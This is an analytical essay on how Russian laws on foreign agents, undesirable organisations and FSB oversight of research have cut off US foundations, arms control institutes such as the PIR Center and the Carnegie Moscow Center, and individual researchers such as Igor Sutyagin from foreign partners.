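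Open Society chose to keep funding Russian organisations until it was banned. Its president wrote in the summer that it would go on supporting them "within the limits of the law", according to Philanthropy New York's *OSF to Continue Grantmaking in Russia* (2015). This gave its grantees about four more months of support. Open Society could probably wait because it had fewer people to protect. The Interpreter's *Russia Update* (2015) notes that Soros's foundation had left Russia in 2003 and continued to make grants from abroad, whereas MacArthur had an office with local staff. The C.S. Mott Foundation, another American donor on the list, decided in July to stop funding work in Russia, as MacArthur did.

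Tatyana Lokshina of Human Rights Watch said at the time that the law was having consequences before it had begun to function. If a government can get rid of a foundation by publishing a list, it does not have to defend a ban or prosecute anyone. Counting only bans is also misleading, because it leaves out MacArthur and Mott.

### What MacArthur had paid for

MacArthur has published two very different totals for its work in Russia. In its 2015 statement, it reported more than $173 million in grants since 1992. A later MacArthur page gives $107 million for 1991 to 2015, in over 1,800 grants to more than 1,300 organisations and individuals. The gap may be partly due to what each figure covers. The lower figure covers recipients in Russia, while the higher one covers grants to advance higher education and human rights there and to limit nuclear proliferation. The higher figure could therefore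 include money that went to American universities for work with Russian partners, though MacArthur does not say whether it does.

In 2014, its last full year of grantmaking in Russia, MacArthur paid $5 million to 41 Russian organisations, or about $122,000 each. If the $107 million total is right, the foundation averaged a little over $4 million a year over the whole period, so it was not winding down when the senators named it. If the $173 million total is right, the average was about $7 million and 2014 was below it. In either case, a foundation that was already leaving would be unlikely to have given this much to so many organisations.

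The foundation gives no total for its funding of security work. Adding up the grants to the PIR Center and two other Moscow institutes in its separate grant lists gives a minimum.

| Grantee | Years of grants | Nuclear and arms control work | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIR Center | 1995–2012 | $3,364,216 | none |
| Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies | 1993–2013 | $1,752,000 | $1,392,078 |
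| Center for Energy and Security Studies | 2012 | $400,000 | none |
| Total | | $5,516,216 | $1,392,078 |

That is about 5 percent of the lower total and 3 percent of the higher one. The true share must be larger, since some of the scholars who won individual grants presumably worked on security, and a late initiative on Russia's role in the world also paid for nuclear security projects. Security was still a small part of the whole. A programme for science centres at Russian state universities, which MacArthur ran with the education ministry, received more than $30 million over 14 years. The competition for individual researchers and journalists received over $14 million, more than a third of it for work on energy and the environment.

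The senators put MacArthur on the stop-list alongside donors to democracy and human rights groups. MacArthur had itself funded work against police abuse and for access to the European Court of Human Rights. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone objected to its nuclear grants, and the arms control institutes lost a donor largely because of its other grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which was not on the stop-list, kept funding the PIR Center for three more years.

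### Two arms control institutes after MacArthur

The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies developed around the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, one of Russia's best technical universities. It taught young scientists a skill few people had, which was applying physics and engineering to disarmament questions such as how to verify that a state has dismantled a warhead.

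The MacArthur Foundation's *Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies* lists $2,584,187 in grants to the centre from 1993 to 2009, less than half of it for disarmament and nonproliferation. The first two grants were for research and education on energy and the environment. The largest, $915,400 in 2000, paid for a graduate programme in economics and business management, and a second grant for business training followed in 2003. From 2001, MacArthur supported the technical training in disarmament almost without a break, through five grants of between $165,109 and $450,000.

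The MacArthur Foundation's *Autonomous Non-Commercial Organization, "Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies"* lists two more grants, worth $559,891 together. The new legal name suggests that the centre had become a separate nonprofit by 2011. The 2011 grant was the last of the five for training, and it ran out in 2013 or 2014. The final grant, $275,000 in 2013, was for research. Half of the project examined Russia's plans for nuclear power and spent fuel, and the other half examined how long-range conventional weapons might affect future cuts in nuclear weapons. The grant covered part of the staff's salaries, as well as travel, workshops and publications.

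MacArthur therefore stopped paying for the centre's training before the undesirable-organisation law existed. The 2013 grant ran for two years and two months, so it ended between early 2015 and early 2016, at about the time the foundation was leaving Russia. The departure ruled out a renewal but probably interrupted little work in progress. It is unclear who, if anyone, took over the centre's costs, or whether the training outlived the 2011 grant. A course like this can end without any register recording it, simply because a few physicists no longer have time to teach it.

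More is known about the Center for Energy and Security Studies (CENESS), which has operated in Moscow since 2008. Its founding director, Anton Khlopkov, is a former executive director of the PIR Center. The MacArthur Foundation's *Center for Energy and Security Studies* records one grant, of $400,000 in 2012. It paid for studies of how to convert Russia's research reactors from weapons-usable uranium to a safer fuel, lease nuclear fuel to countries new to nuclear power, and dispose of plutonium. The grant's term was three years and ten months, so on paper it outlasted MacArthur's Moscow office.

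CENESS stayed active after the funding ended. In November 2019 its Moscow Nonproliferation Conference drew 286 experts from more than 38 countries, including the United States, Iran, North Korea and China, as well as senior officials from the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency. CENESS also publishes the journal *Nuclear Club* twice a year. By its own account, it is the only nongovernmental think tank on nonproliferation with a representative on the advisory board of Russia's Security Council, which coordinates the country's security policy.

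CENESS does not name its current funders in its description of itself, so it is impossible to tell whether the state, the nuclear industry or other foreign donors made up the difference. Its seat on the advisory board suggests that officials left it alone because, like the PIR Center, it was useful to them. A gathering in Moscow where Americans and North Koreans meet serves Russian diplomacy whatever anyone says there. Training is harder to judge. CENESS's stated projects are research, a journal and conferences, none of which replaces a course in the physics of disarmament.

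Other grantees had fewer options. Viktor Voronkov, who directed a sociology institute that won a MacArthur grant in 2012, called the foundation the "main partner for Russian science" after Soros reduced his funding, according to The Interpreter. Yelena Topoleva-Soldunova, a member of Putin's human rights council, expected universities outside the capital to suffer most, because Russia had few other sources of support. Russian donors were unlikely to replace the lost grants for work on contentious subjects. *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression* notes that the public may prefer to give to health, education and poverty relief, which leaves groups that work on contentious issues short of money.

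### Do donors usually leave?

Most cross-country research on how donors respond when governments restrict foreign funding concerns aid from governments. In *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?*, Dupuy and Prakash (2018) studied the period from 1993 to 2012, when dozens of developing countries limited the foreign aid that nonprofits could receive. A country that adopted such a law received 32 percent less aid from individual donor governments in the following years. The drop remained after they controlled for levels of democracy and civil liberties, so they attribute it to the loss of nonprofits as a channel for delivering aid rather than to donors' disapproval of a less democratic government.

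Donors that stay often change what they fund. *Are Donors Really Responding?* (2017), which covers every country that received aid between 1981 and 2012, finds that donors cut aid overall and also moved money away from politically sensitive subjects. In a later version of the study, covering 148 countries, Chaudhry and Heiss find that legal barriers to advocacy in particular reduced aid.

The losses fall most heavily on democracy programmes. Between 2005 and 2019, the donor governments that gave the largest share of their aid to such programmes cut this spending by about 70 percent after a recipient country passed a restrictive law, or around $3.3 million a year for each donor-recipient pair. Their aid for services and infrastructure fell much less, if at all. Governments that had never prioritised democracy programmes made no lasting change.

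American foundations have been less willing to withdraw. Between 2000 and 2012, 158 of them made a set of 2,777 grants to local nonprofits in 124 countries, 21 of which passed a restrictive law during that period. After the law, the number of grants and the number of foundations making them rose faster in those 21 countries than in the others, and the amount of money did not fall significantly. This is some reason to doubt that a foundation will leave a country merely because the government has made its grants more difficult.

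These figures are all hard to apply to an arms control institute. Most government aid pays for things like clinics, schools and election monitoring. A nonproliferation centre delivers no services, and whether its research counts as politically sensitive depends on the reader. The data on foundations also end before May 2015. They record only whether a law exists, so a reporting requirement counts the same as a near-total block on foreign money.

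MacArthur's conduct suggests that the type of law matters a great deal. Like the foundations in the grant data, it kept making grants in Russia for three years after the foreign-agent law. It left within two months of the undesirable-organisation law, which could ban it, and thirteen days after the senators published their list. Worsening relations with the United States and Alexeyeva's advice may have prepared its leaders to leave, but neither explains why they left just then. Because of the law, its Russian arms control grantees lost, at most, the years of support that remained before MacArthur ended all its nuclear grantmaking.

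### The register in late 2026

Prosecutors at first used the law sparingly, adding no more than four organisations a year from 2015 to 2019, according to a count by the Russian outlet Verstka cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia deems record number of organizations 'undesirable' in 2024*. In 2024 they added 65. Human Rights Watch, which is itself on the register, counted 124 additions between July 2025 and July 2026, bringing the total since 2015 to 367. At least sixteen more have followed, including eleven in October 2026. On 6 November the Justice Ministry listed the Estonian, Georgian, Lithuanian and German branches of Reforum Space, a network of community centres for Russian emigrants, according to Kommersant's *Минюст внес четыре центра Reforum Space в перечень нежелательных организаций* (2026).

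The early bans mostly concerned donors, but the register now also includes universities. In *‘Admission Is Now a One-Way Ticket’* (2026), The Moscow Times counted at least 18 Western universities, educational alliances and programmes that Russia had banned in five years. Yale is among them, as is Bard College, which prosecutors banned in 2021. The University of California, Berkeley, was banned in March 2026. Liberty Forward, an advocacy group, estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 Russians could face legal risks because of their ties to such institutions.

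Several of these universities teach or study international security. Prosecutors banned Tufts and its Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy together, around the start of April 2026. *Russia labels GW as ‘undesirable’ organization, citing program’s claims about Ukraine war* (Iglesias, 2025) reports that prosecutors banned George Washington University on 29 December 2025 over the Russia Program at its school of international affairs, accusing the program of discrediting Russia. Stanford, one of the American universities that Carnegie Corporation of New York had paid to work with Russian partners, is also on the register. A Russian physicist who joined a Stanford workshop on warhead verification today would risk prosecution, even if no money changed hands.

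Smaller networks may matter more to working scientists than famous universities do. Prosecutors banned the Russian-American Science Association on the same day as Berkeley. The association connects Russian-speaking scientists in the United States, mostly in technological fields. Denis Vavaev of Liberty Forward thinks banning it did more damage to Russian science than banning Berkeley. This is plausible, because researchers in Russia often find American co-authors through professional associations.

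The law also affects Russians who have emigrated. From 1997 MacArthur helped build up the social sciences at several Russian institutions, including the Moscow School of Social and Economic Sciences. In 2023 former instructors from that school founded a faculty of liberal arts in Montenegro, which the government there accredited a year later. Meduza's *They left Russia to keep teaching* (2026) reported that Russian prosecutors banned the new faculty in August 2026. Under a law from the same month, if a court finds exiles guilty of taking part in a banned organisation, even as a minor offence, they can no longer renew their passports at a Russian consulate, and the state freezes their bank accounts and property in Russia.

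## The closing of the Carnegie Moscow Center

Unlike the PIR Center, the Carnegie Moscow Center was a branch of an American organisation, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It outlasted the MacArthur Foundation's Moscow office by more than six years, although its American parent ought to have made it an easier target. The Justice Ministry closed it and fourteen other foreign offices in April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

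### A foreign branch with Russian authors

According to a history that the Carnegie Moscow Center published for its fifteenth anniversary, the Endowment decided to open the center in 1992, President Yeltsin signed a decree allowing it in 1993, and work began in 1994. This is probably why accounts of its founding differ. The center started with seminars in two small rented rooms. By 2009 it was holding up to 150 events a year and issuing about thirty publications, and its journal *Pro et Contra* had nearly 4,000 subscribers. Its speakers had included both Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov and the liberal politician Boris Nemtsov.

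It did all this with a small staff. Bershidsky (2015), in *Putin Hurts a Think Tank by Not Banning It*, counted ten senior researchers. Most of the experts were Russians, and they wrote largely in Russian for Russian readers. Their employer was in Washington, so they did not depend on a ministry or the Academy of Sciences for their Carnegie salaries.

Alexei Arbatov, a former member of parliament, took over the center's nonproliferation programme in March 2004. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Former Duma Deputy Alexei Arbatov Joins Carnegie Moscow Center* (2004), he was to examine how the recognised nuclear states themselves undermine nonproliferation. He worked with Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general, and Peter Topychkanov, who had joined the center as a young researcher. They produced books on weapons in space, the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and US-Russian nuclear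 relations, many in both Russian and English.

The programme also gave Russian specialists regular contact with people who later held office in the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, a former senior official in the US energy department, became the center's director in January 2006 and co-chaired the programme. By 2009 she was representing the United States in talks on reducing strategic arms, and Dmitri Trenin, a former Soviet army colonel, had succeeded her as director.

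American foundations supplied much of the money that can be traced. Five of them, including Carnegie Corporation of New York and MacArthur, paid for a nonproliferation conference in Moscow in 2000, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In February 2012, five months before the foreign-agent law, MacArthur gave the center $2.5 million (Carnegie Endowment, *Carnegie Moscow Center Receives MacArthur Award for Creative and Effective Institutions*, 2012). That award was about three quarters of what MacArthur gave the PIR Center in seventeen years.

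### How the center outlasted two laws

The foreign-agent law of 2012 did not apply to the center because it was legally part of a foreign organisation. The chairman of a Russian environmental organisation in St Petersburg told Bellona (2015) that only Russian organisations could be foreign agents. The center therefore avoided the label, audits and reports that the ministry imposed on the PIR Center.

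A foreign branch had a different weakness because it needed a place on the Justice Ministry's register of foreign organisations' offices. *Rights Groups Condemn 'Dangerous' Russian Undesirables Law* (Balmforth, 2015) quotes Tanya Lokshina of Human Rights Watch as saying that the government could close her organisation's Moscow office "in a fraction of a second" without any new law. The same applied to the Carnegie office.

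The undesirable-organisation law did cover the center. On 25 May 2015, two days after the Kremlin announced that Putin had signed the law, a little-known nationalist member of parliament, Vitaly Zolochevsky, asked prosecutors to check the center and four other groups. Members of four of the five groups told Balmforth that Zolochevsky did not seem to know the text of the law. One of the five, Memorial, was a Russian organisation, so the law could not apply to it. By late July nothing had come of the request. The senators' "stop-list" that month omitted the center but named three of the center's funders: MacArthur, Mott and the Open Society Foundations.

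Critics thought the center had secured this tolerance by avoiding subjects that would annoy the Kremlin. *How a U.S. Think Tank Fell for Putin* (Kirchick, 2015) describes the departures of three well-known analysts of Russian politics, all critical of Putin. Nikolai Petrov left in January 2013 after the center cancelled his programme on society and the regions. Maria Lipman lost her job in the summer of 2014, and the center closed *Pro et Contra*, which she edited, with two years left on a $350,000 MacArthur grant. Lilia Shevtsova left that October and said the center had been squeezing out different points of view.

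Petrov believed that Trenin had wanted to protect the center's role in high-level communication on nuclear issues and had seen domestic politics as a source of trouble. Trenin had publicly denied retreating from domestic politics. *No Shadows on This Think Tank* (Trenin, 2012), a letter from December 2012, said that the domestic politics programme was "alive and well" and that Lipman would soon direct it. Within two years, she was no longer at the center. The Endowment said it was replacing the journal with a Russian-language website and denied political motives. Lipman said she had no reason to doubt that denial, but she noticed that the center held far fewer events on current developments in Russia.

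Kirchick was not neutral, having signed an open letter against a peace plan for Ukraine that Arbatov and other Russian and American experts had drafted on the Finnish island of Boisto in June 2014. No Ukrainians took part in the meeting, but a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service did, and the Russian foreign ministry welcomed the plan. Bershidsky replied that carrying unofficial messages was a legitimate job for a think tank, and that the plan closely resembled the ceasefire both sides accepted in February 2015. He added that the center gave no grants, which may have made it seem less dangerous than MacArthur, and that at least one of its newer staff, Alexander Baunov, was certainly no admirer of Putin.

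Both writers thought Russian officials might find the center useful as a channel to the West, which is probably much of the reason officials tolerated it. The PIR Center seems to have survived for a similar reason. Whatever the motive for the departures, the Carnegie center lost its best-known domestic critics more than seven years before it closed, while its arms control programme continued.

### The deregistrations of April 2022

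In March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia criminalised independent reporting on the war and public opposition to it. Early in April, an appeals court upheld the liquidation of Memorial. On 8 April, the Justice Ministry cancelled the registrations of fifteen foreign organisations, including Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Carnegie Endowment. Amnesty International explained that removal from the register effectively closed an office.

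The ministry said it had found violations of Russian law but gave no details. It was probably removing Western institutions as a group, whatever each of them had published. ZOiS's *On the ban on international institutions in Russia* (2022) lists Germany's political foundations and the Moscow bureau of the DFG, the German research funding body, among those that lost their licences the same day. Human Rights Watch had no doubt that officials were punishing it for its reporting on the war, according to Kimball's *Kremlin Censors Independent Voices on Foreign Affairs* (2022), but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the DFG bureau supported academic exchange and did not investigate the war.

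The Carnegie Endowment announced on 18 April that the Russian government had forced it to close the center after twenty-eight years. Its *Statement on Closing of Carnegie Moscow Center* (2022) predicted that the decision would deepen Russia's isolation and said its scholars would continue their work.

The possible causes of the closing are fairly easy to separate. The donors had not left, since Carnegie Corporation of New York made a grant for the Moscow center as late as March 2022. The government did not need the laws of 2012 or 2015 to close the center, because it could already close a foreign branch by cancelling its registration. It had held that power for years but used it against the center only when it was at war and relations with the West had collapsed.

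### Where the staff went

The center's staff split over the war. Jeffery's *Dmitri Trenin* reports that Trenin argued in the early 2000s that Russia should join NATO and the European Union. When the center closed, he called the matter a "sensitive topic" and declined to comment. By the end of November 2022 he was arguing that Russia should take control of eastern, southern and central Ukraine, according to a hostile opinion article in The Hill. The Moscow Times' *Russian Analysts Join Exodus as Political Think Tanks Shuttered* (2022) reports that others left Russia, but that Andrei Kolesnikov, one of the center's leading political analysts, said in April 2022 that he had no plans to leave soon.

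A year later the Endowment opened a successor, the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, in Berlin. Its director, Alexander Gabuev, specializes in Russian foreign policy and relations with China and had worked for Carnegie since 2015. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) named nine other scholars, including Baunov and Kolesnikov, who had written for the Moscow center.

Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, the nonproliferation team of 2009, were not among the nine. The Berlin center therefore preserved the Endowment's political analysis of Russia better than its Russian work on arms control. A political analyst can follow Russia from Berlin through sources and published data, but an arms control specialist who wants to influence Russian policy needs access to the officers and diplomats in Moscow who make that policy.

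After the closure, the Russian authorities went on to act against the Endowment itself and against Gabuev.

| Date | Measure | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | Justice Ministry cancels the Moscow office's registration | The center has to close |
| 14 April 2023 | Ministry labels the Endowment a foreign agent | The label reaches the parent organisation abroad |
| May 2023 | Ministry labels Gabuev a foreign agent | He has to mark his publications and posts |
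| 1 July 2024 | Prosecutors declare the Endowment undesirable | Russians who take part in its work risk prosecution |
| 18 July 2024 | Ministry enters the ban on its register | The Endowment appears on the official list |
| April 2025 | State media report criminal charges against Gabuev | He faces prosecution if he returns |
| May 2025 | Gabuev appears in the Interior Ministry's wanted database | Police in Russia have him on record as wanted |

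By 2023 foreign ownership no longer kept the Endowment off the foreign-agent register. According to OVD-Info, the official reason for the label was that the Endowment had spread false information about state bodies' decisions and policies. The label came twelve days before the Endowment announced the Berlin center. OVD-Info lists the reason for the July 2024 ban as unknown, and The Moscow Times, in *Russia Bans Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), could not establish one either. The newspaper had a stake in the story because the ministry put its publisher on the same list that day, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

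The ban did more than the closure to separate researchers in Russia from their former employer. For over two years after the office closed, a Moscow scholar could still write for the Endowment without breaking the undesirable-organisation law. Since the ban in July 2024, writing for the Berlin center has carried the risk of prosecution. The charges against Gabuev include taking part in the activities of an undesirable organisation (his employer) and leaving the foreign-agent label off his Telegram posts, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Issues Arrest Warrant for Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center Director* (2025). He was already abroad, so the warrant mainly prevents him from returning to Russia.

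### Four advisers from state institutions

Experts employed by the state also lost positions. On 28 March 2022, eleven days before the deregistrations, Putin signed a decree removing four senior experts from the Russian Security Council's scientific council, a 152-member body that advises on security policy.

Sergey Rogov, 73, was scientific director of the Institute for the USA and Canada at the Russian Academy of Sciences. He had spent years in Track 1.5 talks with American and European experts and officials. Alexander Panov was chief researcher at the same institute. Alexey Gromyko, a grandson of the Soviet foreign minister, directed the academy's Institute of Europe, and Alexander Nikitin ran a centre at MGIMO, the foreign ministry's university.

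All four were among the more than one hundred experts, 23 of them Russian, who had signed an international appeal on 3 March. The appeal grew out of a dialogue that Rogov and Gromyko chaired with the head of a European think tank, on reducing the risk of a military clash between Russia and NATO. The signatories called for an unconditional ceasefire and a negotiated settlement, asked all sides to avoid nuclear threats, and urged Russia and the United States to resume talks on strategic stability. They gave conventional arms control advice and did not single out Russia for blame.

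The Security Council's staff told the newspaper *Kommersant* that the decree was meant to "update" the council. Gromyko said on television that nobody had told the four why they had been removed, and he defended the appeal as in Russia's national interest. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, links the removals to the appeal. His association had worked with Rogov, so he was sympathetic to the four, but the timing supports that link.

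The decree took away the four's channel to the government but not their posts, and Kimball still listed them under their usual titles in May. Even so, other Russian specialists could see that some of the best-connected people in their field had lost their official standing for appealing for a ceasefire. The decree also showed that Putin could withdraw, without explanation, a seat like the one CENESS holds.

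### Security institutes since the closure

Russia still has many security institutes, including MGIMO, the large research institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and nonprofits such as the PIR Center. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service says none of them is independent. By its account, state bodies send institutes lists of topics six months to a year ahead and add urgent requests in between. The institutes compete for officials' attention with the intelligence agencies, which usually have more influence. The service also accuses the Kremlin of using scholars to pass false signals to the West, such as hints of concessions over Ukraine or of nuclear escalation.

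The service names no cases to support these claims. It also wants Western governments to restrict Russian institutes much as they have restricted Russian state media, which gives it a reason to describe all the institutes as instruments of the state. Its claim that Russian institutes have always been subordinate to the state is too sweeping, because it does not account for the new think tanks of the 1990s. Its description of what happens to dissenters is more convincing, because it fits the removal of the four advisers well.

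Russian specialists have nevertheless continued to disagree in print about nuclear weapons. In June 2023 Sergei Karaganov, a prominent Moscow foreign policy scholar, argued in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs* that Russia might have to use nuclear weapons against European countries to stop the West from supporting Ukraine. Trenin, who had worked with Arbatov at the Carnegie Moscow Center for years, wrote in the same journal that Russia should make its nuclear threat more credible. Arbatov and two colleagues at IMEMO, the state institute for international affairs, answered in *Kommersant* that nuclear war was a bad way to solve problems.

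This was a real dispute on a serious question, but the critics of nuclear use were not opposing the president. At a public forum that October, Putin told Karaganov he saw no need to change Russia's nuclear doctrine. Putin widened the conditions for nuclear use in November 2024, so criticism of the new doctrine by a state-employed specialist would be better evidence of independence than the 2023 exchange.

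Arbatov's reply also shows that if Western governments followed the Estonian advice and shut out every Russian institute, they would lose contact with specialists who argue against nuclear use as well as those who carry the Kremlin's messages. Russia's own laws have already cut many of the links these specialists still had abroad.

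## Russian rules that reach individual researchers

The Russian state can punish a researcher for working with foreigners even when no institute or donor involved is on a register. In October 1999, almost thirteen years before the foreign-agent law, the Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested Igor Sutyagin, an arms control researcher who had done paid work for a British consultancy. A Moscow court later sentenced him to fifteen years for treason. Since 2021 the government has added several rules for individuals and their foreign contacts that together cover much of an arms control specialist's ordinary work.

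### The Sutyagin case

Sutyagin headed the department of military-technical and military-economic policy at the Institute of the USA and Canada, where two of the advisers Putin dismissed in 2022 also worked. According to the European Court of Human Rights judgment in *Sutyagin v. Russia* (2011), the FSB first opened a case over a 1998 book on Russia's strategic nuclear weapons, which allegedly contained state secrets. Officers searched his flat and questioned him over three days without a lawyer. They then accused him of committing treason by selling information to Alternative Futures, a consultancy based in Britain.

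By September 2000 the charges covered 38 topics and seven meetings in Birmingham, London, Budapest and Brussels. Prosecutors said the two people Sutyagin had met were US intelligence officers who used the firm as cover. He agreed he had gathered information for the firm but said all of it came from Russian and foreign publications. His institute's director testified that Sutyagin had no access to secrets at work and that the institute held none.

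The first court to hear the case, in Kaluga, found the charges too vague to judge because, for most of the topics, they did not make clear exactly what information Sutyagin had allegedly passed on. The military's experts had also relied on a classified defence ministry order that he had never seen to decide what was secret. The court could have acquitted him, as his lawyers argued, but in December 2001 it sent the case back for more investigation and kept him in custody. Investigators returned with five topics: Russia's missile early-warning system, the army's failure to set up all its planned "permanent readiness" units, options for the nuclear forces up to 2007, a version of the MiG-29 fighter, and future air-to-air missiles.

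In 2000, military experts had cleared two of the five, concluding that the material on readiness units and nuclear options could have come from open sources and contained no state secrets. A new panel disagreed in 2002. At the jury trial in 2004, the judge excluded both earlier reports for procedural faults but admitted the 2002 report over the defence's objection that it had the same faults.

The judge also refused to ask the jurors whether the information was secret or had come from closed sources. Russian law reserves legal questions for the judge, and secrecy is arguably one of them, but the source of the information is harder to describe as a legal question. The jurors decided only whether he had met the officers, handed over the information and taken money, and whether he was guilty and deserved leniency. They convicted him unanimously, and the judge ruled that the information was secret.

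KHPG's *Strasbourg finds that Russia violated Igor Sutyagin’s right to liberty* reports that in May 2011 the European Court found one breach of Sutyagin's right to liberty and two of his right to a fair trial. The Russian courts had detained him for too long before trial, and the court that convicted him was not independent and impartial. The Moscow Times reports that the proceedings had lasted four years and nine months.

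He was already free by the time of the ruling. Russia had sent him to Britain in July 2010 in a prisoner exchange with the United States, after he signed a clemency petition admitting guilt. He later said he had signed under duress.

The European Court ruled on the procedure and did not decide whether Alternative Futures was an intelligence front. If it was, Sutyagin chose the wrong client, though a researcher in a provincial Russian town had few ways to check who was behind a British consultancy. Otherwise, he went to prison for compiling published facts for money. Either way, foreign-paid security research was dangerous in Russia long before the laws on organisations, and researchers could not count on their use of open sources as a defence.

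Other scientists had similar trials. Valentin Danilov, a physicist in Krasnoyarsk, was arrested in 2001 in an FSB treason case over information for China. A jury acquitted him in 2003, but the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal and a second jury convicted him. He was sentenced to 13 years and paroled in 2012, according to Radio Free (2020). Christos Pourgourides, who had investigated such trials for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), called the period one of "spy mania" in a statement published by PACE (2011).

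### The list of unclassified topics

On 1 October 2021 the FSB published a list of sixty topics on which information was not secret but could, in its view, help foreigners harm Russia's security. Anyone who collected such information risked being labelled a foreign agent. The legal basis was a late-2020 amendment to the foreign-agent law, according to Meduza (2021).

The first item on the list, according to Current Time, was assessing or forecasting how Russia's military-political and strategic situation might develop, which is most of what security think tanks do. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that other items covered the location, numbers and armaments of military forces, military purchases, and problems holding back the space agency Roskosmos.

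The FSB replaced this list in November 2022 and widened the new one in November 2026. According to Meduza's *Russia's FSB expands list of sensitive information* (2026), the additions include the salaries of defence-industry employees, cooperation between defence companies and weapons developers, and the foreign-made components that defence companies use.

Suppose an analyst in Moscow studies Russia's missile forces and sometimes writes for an American institute. She can do all the tasks below using satellite images, tender notices and newspapers.

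| Ordinary task | Listed topic | Version of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many missiles a base holds | Location, numbers and armaments of forces | 2021 |
| Forecasting Russia's response to a new American missile defence | Development of the military-political and strategic situation | 2021 |
| Inferring production rates from published tenders | Military purchases and contracts | 2021 |
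| Explaining delays in a Roskosmos rocket programme | Problems constraining the development of Roskosmos | 2021 |
| Working out which design bureau supplies which missile plant | Cooperation between defence companies and weapons developers | 2026 |
| Checking whether a missile plant depends on imported electronics | Foreign-made components in the defence industry | 2026 |

The 2021 wording is no longer in force, so her lawyer would have to check each task against the current text. According to Kommersant's *ФСБ расширила перечень сведений, за сбор которых могут признать иноагентом* (2026), that text still covers military and military-technical activity, so she would be unwise to assume that it no longer covers her subject. Sutyagin's work on the early-warning system and on options for the nuclear forces would easily have fallen under the 2021 list, whether or not it was secret.

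According to Meduza, collecting the information can lead to a foreign-agent label only if the collection is targeted and the authorities also find that the person received foreign support or was under foreign influence. OSW's *Rozrost Lewiatana. Nowe uprawnienia Federalnej Służby Bezpieczeństwa FR* (2026), an analysis from a Polish state research centre, makes the stronger claim that spreading the listed information will be illegal. Meduza's reading is more careful about the foreign-agent label, but the extra condition protects researchers only if "foreign influence" has a clear meaning.

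### Foreign influence and confidential cooperation

In July 2022, Russia's parliament passed a new law on people "under foreign influence", which took effect that December. Unlike the 2012 law, it requires no proof of foreign funding. It also dropped the idea of acting in a foreign source's interests, according to the Wilson Center's *Russian “Foreign Agents” Scenario*, which concludes that Russia can now label someone "an agent of nobody". In the Wilson Center's view, publicly disagreeing with the government about Ukraine can be enough to be labelled.

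The justice ministry labelled 16 new foreign agents in 2020, 113 in 2021, 188 in 2022 and 227 in 2023. The steepest rise came before the new law, so the law probably made an existing campaign easier rather than starting one. These figures cover journalists, activists and organisations as well as researchers, and do not show how many worked on security.

The foreign agent label now imposes much more on an individual than the duty to mark publications. Foreign agents may not teach minors or produce educational material for them, so schools have to check guest lecturers as well as staff. They have also lost access to government support, which could hurt a scientist at a state institute more than losing a foreign grant. Since 2023, people who help a foreign agent break the rules have also been liable, and since 2024, companies have been barred from advertising on a foreign agent's platforms.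 Under a 2025 change, a single breach of a foreign agent's duties can lead to criminal prosecution.

A researcher without the label can also go to prison. In 2022 Russia made "confidential cooperation" with foreigners a crime under Article 275.1 of the criminal code, punishable by up to eight years in prison. Kommersant reports that passing on information from the FSB list may count as this offence if it threatens national security. According to OSW, the charge can be treason in special cases. When the court sentenced Sutyagin, treason carried 12 to 20 years.

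The new offence is easier to prove than the charge against Sutyagin in one respect, since the information need not be secret. If the missile analyst publishes her estimate, she gives the justice ministry evidence for a foreign-agent label, but if she discusses it privately with an American co-author, a prosecutor could call the correspondence confidential. Few such exchanges will lead to a trial, but she cannot know in advance which ones.

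### Clearing foreign partners with the FSB

In June 2025 Putin signed a law requiring the FSB's approval for foreign participation in certain fields of research. *Федеральный закон от 24.06.2025 N 159-ФЗ* (2025) requires the institution doing the research, whatever its legal form or ownership, to report planned work with foreign citizens, foreign organisations or Russian organisations with foreign founders. The institution must report this work even if no money changes hands.

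A government decree of November 2025 sets out the procedure for civilian research with foreign partners. A note from a Russian law firm, *Scientific Activities Involving Foreign Counterparties Will Be Subject to Coordination* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2025), explains that the institution enters the project in a state research database by 1 April of the financial year, and the science ministry handles the filing. The FSB then has 60 days to approve or reject the foreign partner. The whole review can take up to 70 days, according to *Research under Surveillance* (Russian Life, 2025), which draws on the Russian outlet Takie Dela.

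The FSB can refuse the foreign partner's participation, but only in fields on a list that the government had not issued by mid-December 2025. Headlines announcing that Russian scientists could no longer work with foreigners were therefore premature. Officials had said they would base the list on areas critical to national security and economic development. A joint project on verifying the dismantling of warheads would likely fall in a listed field. A policy conference is less likely to be covered, because it may not count as scientific research.

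The rule also takes effect in stages, which explains some conflicting reports about when it began. The relevant part of the law entered into force on 1 March 2026. The rule has applied since 1 April 2026 to universities and research organisations that do budget-funded work on a state assignment. All other organisations, including private nonprofits, have until 1 September 2028.

A less noticed part of the law requires universities and research organisations that use public money to register research agreements with foreign partners if the Russian side takes on no financial obligations to the foreign partner. That seems to cover incoming foreign grants as well as unpaid collaborations. Institutions had until 1 December 2025 to register most of their existing agreements. The state can now see these agreements in one database, including those that need no FSB approval.

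The chair of the Association of Lawyers of Russia, Vladimir Gruzdev, defended the bill as a way to control the transfer of results abroad without limiting scientific freedom (The Moscow Times, 2025, citing the business daily *Vedomosti*). A state has a legitimate interest in what its weapons scientists share, but the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the law enforcement agencies got their projects removed from the state database, according to The New Times' *Today, the law on FSB control over science, education, and technologies* (2025). These bodies presumably have their own secrecy rules, so the practical effect of the law is to extend the FSB's supervision of civilian science.

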